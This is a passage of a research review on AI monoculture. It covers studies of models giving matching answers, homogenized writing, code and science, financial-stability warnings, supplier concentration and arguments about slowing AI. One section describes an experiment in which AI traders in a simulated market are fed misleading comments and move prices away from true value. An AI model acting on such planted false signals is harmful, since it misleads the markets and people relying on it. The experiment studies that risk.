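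The models were still worse than people at avoiding matching answers. Copies of Google's Gemma3-27B gave the same answer 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ. The written reasoning of most models showed that they understood the task and were looking for obscure answers. But two copies looking for an obscure city can easily choose the same one. Choosing at random works better. When the options are the 26 letters of the alphabet, a player who picks at random avoids a match 96% of the time, whichever letter the partner picks.

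Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make the models differ. When they told each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced matches, but it made the models worse at matching when the task required it. Giving the models the personal characteristics of human participants brought the copies closer to human behavior, but a difference remained.

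Pairing different models reduced unwanted matches from 27% to 8%, which is the best evidence in these studies that using several models can add variety. But variety was easy to achieve in this game because almost any answer was acceptable. A doctor can't avoid a shared misdiagnosis by choosing an obscure disease at random. In such cases, variety is most valuable when it comes from different evidence or reasoning, which the game didn't test.

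### A simulated market

AI traders in a financial market can affect one another through the price. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied whether similar models would make a market less stable. The researchers first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. Each model responded to every scenario five times, and they averaged its trades.

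When models all buy an underpriced share, they help correct its price, so that kind of agreement is useful. Ross and colleagues therefore removed the part of each model's trading that mispricing could explain and measured how strongly the rest was correlated between models. Across the 21 pairs of models, the correlation rose with the pair's average capability. This held whether they measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes on which model gave better answers. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

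The variance formula for averages implies that this correlation limits how much averaging across models can reduce variance. Ross and colleagues estimate that the average of even an infinitely large group would have a variance of 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Averaging two independent models, each with a variance of 0.021, would reduce the variance by about as much.

The finding about providers is weaker than it looks. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. Three pairs are too few to rule out an effect of the size that Kim and colleagues found. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs provide less evidence on capability than 21 separate observations would. The remainders may include sensible responses to the same price trends and analysts' opinions, so the problem of choosing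 a baseline arises here too. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that changing provider may not restore independence, but they do not show that the choice of provider is irrelevant.

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for a single stock, alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The stock's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The models received a noisy estimate of this value. In each round, the price moved in proportion to total buying minus total selling.

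The price followed the true value more closely as AI models replaced random traders. With only AI traders, the remaining error was smallest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, at about 1.3, and largest for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 2.1. Gemini did best because it traded more aggressively whenever the price was wrong. The improvement over random traders is partly built into the design, since the AI traders had information about the true value that the random traders ignored. Still, the result shows that similar traders can make a market more accurate when their shared information is good.

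The result reversed when the information was misleading. In every round, all the AI traders received eight comments saying that the estimate of true value was 25% to 30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. The more AI traders there were, the further the price moved from the true value. With only AI traders, the average error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Every AI trade had moved the price toward the true value when the comments were mixed and generic, but with the misleading comments only 68% of Gemini's trades, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's did so.

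Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the main danger the argument describes. A manager judging by the ordinary rounds would have wanted more AI traders, but those same traders would have done the most damage when the shared signal failed.

However, the experiment is small and doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. Ross and colleagues ran the ordinary market five times for each setting and the market with misleading comments three times. Each simulated market contained a single family of AI model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of families would have done better. It also had no human traders for comparison, and they too might have believed eight unanimous comments in every round. The random traders couldn't be misled because they didn't read anything.

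The paper's own theory suggests that mixing models would have helped only a little. It divides the shared part of traders' behavior into habits common to one family of models and reactions to conditions that all traders face. Mixing families reduces only the effect of shared habits, while the response to the misleading comments was a reaction to shared conditions. If that is right, protecting a market from this kind of failure requires varied sources of information as well as varied models, because ten models from ten companies could all sell after reading the same false report.

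### Ideas and writing

Doshi and Hauser raised a similar concern about creativity in 2024, before most of these experiments. They reported that help from generative AI improved individual writers' stories but made the stories more alike. Each writer had a good reason to use the AI, and none would have noticed the loss of variety by looking at a single story.

Models also produce a narrower range of writing than the human work they learn from. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that writes only positive reviews of books with a mixed reception. They also found that narrowing can be beneficial, as when models write efficient code more often. Some of the variety lost is just poor work, much as some of the noise in living cells isn't useful.

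Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the broadest claim about similarity between models. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the responses with software that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts with similar meaning and wording score close to 1, and two unrelated texts score close to 0.

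When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They described the responses as forming two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

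Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores make the models look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two metaphors about time share a subject, a length and a style, even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two responses to the same request that express different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

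The example about time was also misleading, but the models still don't look very original. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label the comparison in each response. Of the responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. Of a new set of responses from 15 more recent models, 80% used the river. The responses had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

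Neither study shows that people's answers would be more varied. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a crowd of human writers might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants to test this, but discarded the responses because they suspected that AI had written most of them. If many people now use AI to answer such requests, a human baseline will become harder to obtain as the question becomes more important. Other work provides part of the comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's, and the same was true of the cities, colors and letters chosen in the naming game.

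Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts that asked for originality, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five increased the measured variety of the responses. The wording clearly became more varied, but the evidence that the prompts produced more ideas is weak. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the AI labeler could classify. However, the labeler could classify fewer responses, and the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance.

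Jiang and colleagues want developers to train models to produce varied output by default, because otherwise users have to know which settings to change. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies can add suitable instructions to every request without involving the user. That would be much cheaper than retraining a model, but a few companies would then decide how varied everyone else's writing is.

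## Observations of AI already in use

Two people can consult nearly identical AI models and still produce different work, because they ask different questions and change or ignore some of the answers. Tests of the models therefore can't show whether people's work has become more alike. To find that out, researchers need to compare work from before and after people adopted AI. They have good records of code and scientific papers, but much poorer ones of decisions in finance and government.

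### Computer code

Kaggle's contests suit this question because everyone in a contest works on the same problem. For *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Gordon Burtch collected 61,565 programs that 28,926 people published for 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

He first examined how programmers choose a "seed", a number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable. Machine-learning programs often set one, and almost any number will do. Many programmers use 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used that number, and by May 2026 about 92% did. His estimates imply that the share was rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and by about 1.2 points a month afterward.

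Burtch then compared whole programs using two measures. One compares the literal text, such as the names of variables and commands. The other uses an AI model to represent what a program is meant to do. To check that they measure different things, he wrote 25 test programs combining five methods with five naming styles. The text measure grouped the programs by naming style, and the AI-based measure grouped them by method.

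The text of the contest programs became more similar after ChatGPT's release. By mid-2026, the average distance between two programs in the same contest had fallen by about 9%, and the number of independent ways in which their text varied had fallen from about 33 to 28. The number of independent ways in which their approaches varied stayed at about 25. Most of the convergence was in routine code, such as variable names and the commands that load and plot data. The choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge, and the most unusual programs stayed about as unusual as before. The pattern was the same among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners can't explain it.

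The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is good but not conclusive. The margin of error for the average distance between approaches is wide enough to include a decline as steep as the one in the text. The count of independent approaches is more precise and rules out a decline of that size. However, by the distance measure, approaches were slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written code, an effect about half as large as the one on text. The study also covers only code that people chose to publish, in contests that reward standing out, whereas a programmer fixing a routine fault at work has little reason to look for an original method.

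Kaggle also provides a small test of what happens when conditions change. During a contest, entrants see how well their programs do on one part of the test data, but a hidden part decides the final ranking. Programs tuned too closely to the visible part do worse on the hidden one. Across 129 contests, performance dropped more on average where the code was more uniform. This was because severe drops were roughly twice as common in the most uniform contests. A typical uniform contest did no worse than a typical varied one.

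This is the pattern the bet-hedging argument predicts, but it is only a correlation. Some problems may both favor a single solution and make it easy to tune a program too closely to the visible data. Nearly all the variation in uniformity was between contests with different tasks, and only 3% to 7% was change over time, so the result provides little evidence about AI's own effect. The drops also appeared to be more closely related to similarity of approach than to similarity of text, although Burtch could not reliably separate the two. If similarity of approach is the greater danger, AI has so far mostly standardized the less dangerous part of the code, its text.

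### Scientific research

The largest study of AI and variety in science concluded, more worryingly, that AI tools narrow science's focus. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Its classifications agreed well with the judgments of human experts.

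Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.4 years earlier. These differences greatly overstate what AI does for a scientist, partly because anyone with at least one AI paper counts as a user. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, someone with five papers would have a 5% chance of counting as a user and someone with 50 papers would have a 39% chance, even if AI made nobody more productive. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may also be quicker to try new tools.

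Hao and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching scientists who had similar records in their first three years. Some then began using AI and the others never did. By the tenth year of their careers, the AI users received 24% more citations a year and published 10% more papers. This advantage is far smaller, and some of it may still reflect differences that early records don't capture, such as the field a scientist chose. Even so, it gives each scientist a reason to use AI, whatever the effect on science as a whole.

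To measure how much ground the papers cover, the researchers used software that represents each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field, found the center of each group and measured the distance from the center to the farthest paper:

extent = the largest value of |p − c|

Here p is the position of a paper and c is the center of its group. After 1,000 repetitions, the typical extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of the non-AI papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. This measure depends on one outlying paper in each sample, so the researchers also measured how evenly papers were spread across subjects. The AI papers were more concentrated by that measure too.

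Hao and colleagues describe their result as a shrinking of the topics that science studies, but they compared two groups of papers, not science before and after AI. Suppose a field has 100 topics and its AI papers cover only 60 of them. If those papers add to the existing work, the field still covers 100 topics. It narrows only if scientists leave the other 40 to work on the 60. The career advantages make this plausible, but the comparison does not show that it happened.

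Papers that use related methods may also look alike because they share technical terms. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) partly checks for this by counting topics and including papers that use other methods. In most fields, the five most common topics' share was about 20 percentage points higher among AI papers than among other papers. Papers that reported non-AI methods were about as varied as papers that reported none. So using a method doesn't by itself narrow the range of topics, though a single family of methods, such as electron microscopy, might narrow it as much as AI does.

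AI's need for data is a likely reason for the concentration. Hao and colleagues used how often a topic's papers mentioned data to estimate how much data the topic had. AI use was more common in topics with more data, and the correlation rose from 0.24 in the early decades of machine learning to 0.43 since 2023. AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's funding or earlier influence. Researchers may therefore neglect questions with little data, probably including questions about the early stages of an unfamiliar disease.

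The AI papers also led to less exchange between researchers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without building on each other's results. Some of them duplicate work without knowing it.

It is unknown whether a narrower range of topics has done any harm. Across 252 subfields, the range of topics had almost no relationship with how often papers were cited or how much they changed the direction of research. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that variety does no damage, but it is equally a sign that variety brought no visible benefit, just as it brought none in the eelgrass plots before the geese arrived.

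In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of topics in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 by comparing the technical terms in the full text of pairs of papers. In physics and mathematics, variety did not change. In computer science it fell steadily, but the decline began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences, variety seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but much of that decline came from standard passages about licenses, data and authors' roles, which journals increasingly require. When the researchers removed 105 such phrases, the trend became much flatter.

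Wording did change after 2022. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent, including "underscore", and 199 became less frequent, including "good". The word "delve" rose until 2024 and then fell sharply. As on Kaggle, AI seems to have changed how people express their work more than what they work on.

The two large studies are compatible, because a small group of papers can be unusually concentrated without visibly changing the whole literature. Bekkerman and colleagues did not separate papers whose authors had used AI from the rest. Their measure might also miss a modest narrowing, since two random papers share so few terms. Most of the evidence from Hao and colleagues concerns older kinds of machine learning. They found similar patterns in papers published since 2023, but research projects can take several years, so the effects of today's far more capable models may not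 have reached the journals yet.

### What financial regulators have measured

Financial regulators have written a great deal about the danger that AI will make firms act alike. Their reports combine measurements of how many firms use AI with warnings about what might follow. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives the view of the committee that oversees Britain's financial system. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) is from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), by the scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), covers the European Union. The Bank of England updated its assessment in April 2026 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial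 services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to Parliament from its deputy governor for financial stability.

| Source | What it measured or compiled | What it warned of |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, April 2025 | Firms' current and planned uses of AI, most often to improve internal processes (72%) | Shared flaws that misprice loans; traders who all sell at once; failure of a major AI supplier |
| Financial Stability Board, October 2025 | How authorities in 19 jurisdictions monitor AI | Similar models and data that make markets move together; dependence on a few suppliers |
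| Cecchetti and colleagues, December 2025 | Earlier surveys: most EU banks had no short-term plans for AI in spring 2023; half of insurers in one survey used it in non-life business in 2024 | Similar models, few suppliers, excessive trust and faster reactions |
| Breeden, April 2026 | Evidence that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that endanger the whole system | A possibly rapid rise in risk as firms deploy more of it |

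None of these measurements shows whether firms' decisions have become more alike. The number of firms that use AI is a poor measure of that risk, because a bank that summarizes documents with a language model adds little to the risk of a crash. In 2025 the Bank of England found that fully autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. Cecchetti and colleagues call their list of dangers speculative and say that surveys from 2023 probably no longer describe banks accurately.

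Few financial authorities collect data on whether AI is making markets move together. In a Financial Stability Board survey of its members, most respondents collected data on AI adoption, but only a few collected any on this effect. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. Definitions also differed. Some firms, for example, count a purchased model they have modified as their own, which makes suppliers look less important than they are. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) calls the shortage of evidence an "empirical blind spot".

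ChatGPT outages offer some indirect evidence that many investors were relying on one AI service at the same time. In a working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that the outages were associated with trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This doesn't show that ChatGPT led investors to make the same trades, since it may only have helped them read company news faster.

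Warnings have continued through 2026. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Breeden argued in a speech in Portugal that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under strain. According to OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), she was concerned that trading agents might act identically, and the Bank is studying "kill switches" that could stop them. The Bank is also working with other countries to simulate when AI traders would herd, a question that Ross and colleagues explored on a small scale. But the danger the Bank described as having grown most by the summer was "cyber and operational vulnerabilities", a phrase quoted in AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, which also reports the Bank's concern about the high share prices of AI companies.

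The Bank of England also mentions ways AI could make markets safer, though neither these benefits nor the dangers have been measured. Better use of data might warn heavily indebted funds before a price fall forces them to sell, and investment advice tailored to each client might lead people to hold more varied assets.

### Crowded trades in August 2007

Funds can crowd into similar positions without sharing an AI model. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by statistical models lost large amounts within days, although the wider stock market did not fall comparably. Each fund had spread its money over hundreds of shares, so it looked well diversified on its own. But many funds had studied similar data and chosen similar shares to buy and to bet against.

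The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later proposed an explanation. At least one large fund probably sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then had to sell too. Borrowing made the losses much larger. A fund with $8 of positions for every $1 of its own money loses 24% of that money when the positions lose 3%. By the end of the week prices had largely recovered, so funds that could wait lost much less than those that had to sell at the bottom.

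Because the funds kept their positions secret, Khandani and Lo had to infer this from how a simple simulated strategy would have performed. If they are right, the episode is a good precedent for the fear that AI traders will crowd into the same positions. The shock came from the similarity between the funds' strategies, which arose even though rival firms had built their own models. A rule requiring every fund to use a different AI supplier therefore might not prevent a repeat. Less debt would have protected the funds even with the same strategies.

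The precedent has limits. The funds recovered some of their losses because the shares were still worth roughly what they had been before the sales. If many banks used AI models with the same flaw and lent to people who could never repay, the banks would not recover the money by waiting. The Bank of England compares that danger with the 2008 crisis, when many institutions had misjudged the same risks.

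### How many suppliers there are

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses at the firms surveyed, up from 17% two years earlier. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The top three suppliers accounted for 73% of those named for cloud computing, 44% for models and 33% for data.

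A standard measure of concentration is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would make a market just as concentrated, calculated by dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. This number is below six for cloud computing and at most about 15 for models. Both are generous upper limits, because they assume that the top three suppliers are equal and that all the others are tiny. The survey also counts how often firms named a supplier, not how much they depended on it.

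The British figure of 44% for models is half the 88% that Chin and colleagues cite for the three largest suppliers of language models to businesses. It is older and covers every kind of AI model, including simpler ones for tasks such as detecting fraud. In 2024, large general-purpose models made up only 17% of the uses in the survey. Concentration in finance may rise toward 88% as firms replace specialized models with general ones.

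In its account of who supplied generative AI in 2025, the Financial Stability Board names 13 developers of large models as examples, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. For cloud computing it names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, all of which are also among the 13 developers. It considers specialized chips the most concentrated layer of the supply chain, with Nvidia, AMD, Intel and TSMC as the main companies. The lists are not complete, and new developers have continued to enter the market, but they show that many models can depend on a few cloud providers and chipmakers.

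A bank could therefore buy models from three developers and find that all three run on the same cloud. It would have some protection against one model's mistakes, though less than it might expect, because different companies' models often err together. It would have no protection against a failure of the cloud. A bank can reduce this dependence by running freely downloadable models on its own computers. The Financial Stability Board notes that such models also lower some of the barriers to new competitors. However, thousands of firms may build on the same free model and share its flaws.

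Britain has a legal means of supervising suppliers whose failure could endanger its financial system. A parliamentary committee urged the Treasury to apply it to the main AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied in April, the Treasury had not chosen any company and was still collecting evidence.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how widely a failure in one shared component can spread. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines failed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The Bank of England lists the incident among the causes of temporary outages in important banking and payment services.

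The organizations affected by the CrowdStrike outage did very different work with mostly different software, but they had all installed CrowdStrike's security product. Only a small share of machines failed, but the damage was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organizations that other people depended on. A supplier's market share can therefore be a poor guide to the damage it could do. Computers that didn't run Windows were unaffected, so an organization with a mix of operating systems could keep part of its work going.

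Speed also contributed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but by then it had reached millions of machines, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company later said it would release such updates in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few computers first. However, security companies have a reason to hurry, because a late update leaves computers exposed to new attacks for longer.

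No AI model caused this failure, and it differs from the kind that writers on monoculture fear most. People notice a crashed computer immediately, but if thousands of clinics relied on a model that misread one kind of scan, their computers would seem to work normally and patients might suffer for months before anyone noticed. The outage is therefore good evidence about what happens when a widely used AI service stops working, but much weaker evidence about one that keeps working and gives everyone the same wrong answer.

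### Government

If officials in many countries draft rules with the same few AI models, their policies might become more alike. None of the studies above measures whether this is happening. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) comes closest, but it covers applications for US government research money. It combines confidential proposals with the full record of grants from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Language model use was associated with how proposed ideas compared with recently funded work, and with whether proposals won funding. The later consequences differed between the two agencies. This is evidence that AI already affects which ideas compete for public money, but the applicants are scientists, so we can learn little from it about how governments write policy.

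Officials already use AI. According to Breeden's letter, Bank of England staff use off-the-shelf AI assistants to summarize documents, take notes and write code. Cecchetti and colleagues had Google's NotebookLM draft the summary of their own report, then edited it extensively. They also describe central banks and other public bodies buying ready-made models and adapting them with their own data. These examples show that a shared model could lead several regulators to overlook the same danger, but not that this has happened.

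Finding out would be difficult because governments already copy one another, often on purpose. The EU based its legal definition of AI on one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had updated in 2023. The Financial Stability Board wants regulators to bring their definitions closer together so that they can compare their data. A fair test would need to separate agreements like these from unintended similarities. Luo and colleagues were able to detect Chinese local governments repeating central directives word for word, which suggests a starting point. Researchers could look for unexplained overlaps between the laws of countries with no history of borrowing from each other, and check whether the overlaps grew after officials began to use AI. Researchers would also have to compare what the laws require people to do, because shared wording is weak evidence of shared policy, as the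 Kaggle programs show.

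## Arguments over slowing or dispersing AI optimization

If AI were making laws or businesses more alike, a society that wanted to protect variety could slow the adoption of AI, divide control of it among more decision-makers, or preserve alternatives without doing either. The first two approaches can conflict. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists competition among AI developers and the centralization of power as separate risks. Adding developers would spread power but might also push each one to release systems before they were safe.

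### Keeping options open

The usual reason for going slowly is that it leaves time to change course. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of being able to choose later, after learning more.

Suppose a country can run its clinics on an old system that yields 100 in each of two periods, or on a new AI system that yields 110. With probability p, a flaw appears before the second period and makes the new system worthless. If the country switches completely, it gets 110 in the first period and, if the flaw appears, nothing in the second. If it keeps a fifth of its clinics on the old system, it gets 108 in the first period (0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 100), which is 2 less. But if the flaw appears, it can return every clinic to the old system and get 100 instead of nothing. If no flaw appears, it moves the last fifth to the new system. The reserve therefore pays on average when

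100p > 2

or when the chance of a flaw is above 2%. Nobody knows p, but judging whether it exceeds 2% is easier than estimating it precisely.

The result assumes that the reserve can grow fivefold in time. American seed companies expanded a small stock of seed within a season or two after the corn blight, but doctors take much longer to train. If the reserve can grow by a factor of k, keeping a share r of the clinics in reserve loses 10r and saves 100kr, up to a maximum of 100. The reserve is then worth keeping when p exceeds 1/(10k).

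| How far the reserve can grow in time | Output saved by keeping a fifth | Chance of a flaw above which the reserve pays |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 10% |
| Twofold | 40 | 5% |
| Fivefold | 100 | 2% |

If the reserve cannot grow and the flaw appears without warning during the second period, the country has to keep the reserve in both periods, and the threshold rises to about 18%. Keeping the reserve also means giving up more as AI improves. If the new system yielded 200, keeping a fifth of the clinics on the old one would mean giving up 20 and would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw were above 20%.

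A reserve of people can shrink even if no one is dismissed. For example, a hospital may keep all its doctors but have a much smaller reserve if they always follow the AI. Chin and colleagues accept that losing a skill is harmless when people gain a better one, as when matches replaced rubbing sticks together. But they cite a study of management consultants by Randazzo and colleagues in which those who left both the analysis and the judgment of the results to AI gained no new skills, while those who used AI only for selected tasks improved their own expertise.

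The payments company Klarna cut its reserve of human customer-service agents and then had to rebuild it. According to Chin and colleagues, Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents and resolved routine requests in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. Service then got much worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the company had cut costs too far and promised to rehire staff. Klarna could rehire because other employers still had experienced agents, so the labor market was in effect its reserve. If every company had made the same switch ten years earlier, far fewer experienced agents would have been available.

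In the example, delaying the new system by one period costs 10, while keeping a reserve costs 2, and the delay protects the country only if tests reveal the flaw while nobody is using the system. A reserve protects well against a system that stops working but poorly against one that causes a disaster, so delay becomes the better choice when the flaw does enough damage. Suppose the flaw would do damage worth H if every clinic used the system, and proportionally less if fewer did. The reserve would prevent only a fifth of this damage, while a delay with successful testing would prevent all of it. Because the delay costs 8 more, it is better when 0.8pH exceeds 8, where p is the chance of a flaw. With a 2% chance, H would have to exceed 500, more than twice the country's output over both periods.

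### The price of delay

Delay postpones benefits too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to measure the loss for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out, and such an AI might find cures for most of what kills them. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400, by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases average remaining life when

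(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If better medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research lowers the risk enough to outweigh the deaths that occur during the wait. Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. By a rough calculation with Bostrom's life expectancies, the best wait would be about nine years if research reduced that risk by a tenth every year. If research halved the risk every year, four years would be enough, and if it reduced the risk by only 1% a year, waiting would not be worthwhile. Bostrom reports the same pattern, with most of the best delays shorter than ten years. Under many assumptions, he favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly managed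 pause could do more harm than good.

The 97% figure depends on counting only the average remaining life of people now alive. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of them for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, and including them would probably justify longer waits. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the support for accelerating AI in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries that the race toward superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65.

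Bostrom's figures, even if correct, don't apply to every use of AI. Few people would die because a bank took an extra year to automate its lending. Bostrom's pause before deployment would itself keep options open, so he and cautious writers disagree mostly about how long to wait.

A country that slows down alone may also fall behind its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that winning the race is worth less than the racers suppose. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper argues that AGI brings several independent risks of catastrophe, some of which could arise long after somebody builds it, and that making AI systems do what their developers intend removes only one of them, leaving the winner exposed to the rest. If there were five independent risks of 5% each, removing one would reduce the chance of at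 least one catastrophe only from 23% to 19%.

An agreement could also slow everyone at once. Rodriguez and Cox describe a proposed deal that would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI program. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. The plan relies on the estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. It would slow AI without a single global regulator, but would not by itself make AI systems more varied.

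### The case for dispersing control

Chin and colleagues support dispersal with the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. According to this law, a system can stay in control only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it faces. If twelve kinds of emergency each require a different response and a hospital has only four responses, it will be unable to handle at least eight of them. Chin and colleagues also distinguish the responses a system is capable of from those it will actually use. A heating system with enough power for a blizzard will still fail if somebody has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, a bank may employ experienced loan officers but have little effective variety if they always approve what the model recommends.

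A single controller with enough different responses could satisfy Ashby's law, so the law alone doesn't justify dispersal. Chin and colleagues' case also depends on separate institutions failing for unrelated reasons, which becomes less true as those institutions adopt similar models. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that parts with more freedom can also more easily work against the whole. A delivery company that let its drivers do as they liked would cope better with closed roads, but the drivers could also more easily steal its trucks.

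A moral argument for dispersal comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*. They reject the assumption, which they find in much work on AI safety, that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one set of values. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a quilt from many different patches. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise are the stitches, and the danger is that one patch grows strong enough to destabilize the others. They propose four principles for AI:

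1. Systems should know the setting in which they are working, including local customs and people's roles.
2. Communities should be able to shape the rules of the systems they use.
3. Systems should keep adapting to feedback as those rules change.
4. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over how AI behaves.

One practical reason they give is that an assistant that serves everyone has to suit its least forgiving audience, which makes it bland. A slightly offensive joke may be acceptable from an AI that helps write comedy but not from one that provides technical support. They also recognize that dispersal makes some problems harder to solve. Groups with different values may never agree to start a joint safety project, and each has an incentive to let the others do the work.

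Their proposal does more to protect different values than to guard against shared failures. It would allow developers to adapt many specialized systems from one general model, whose provider would maintain basic safety rules. Many communities could then have assistants that behave differently but share a hidden flaw from that model.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues on political grounds in *All Watched Over* (2026) that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence, however good its intentions. He sees strong pressure toward concentration because AI has improved through more computing power, data and electricity, which few organizations can afford. Personal computers, by contrast, spread because machines became smaller and cheaper. He doubts that a society can concentrate power first and disperse it later, and compares this approach to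 violent revolutions that ended in authoritarian rule.

Barak accepts that AI is dangerous but notes that governments have used real threats to take away freedoms. There were many Soviet spies during the McCarthy period, and the US National Security Agency was watching real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its surveillance. Barak argues that, in hindsight, the loss of liberty was not worth it. This is a good warning about moderate threats, but it is less persuasive about threats to everyone, because people can judge a trade-off in hindsight only if they survive it. Barak also wants society to be empirical about risks, but if society waits for evidence of a first global catastrophe, that evidence will come too late.

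### When one failure is enough

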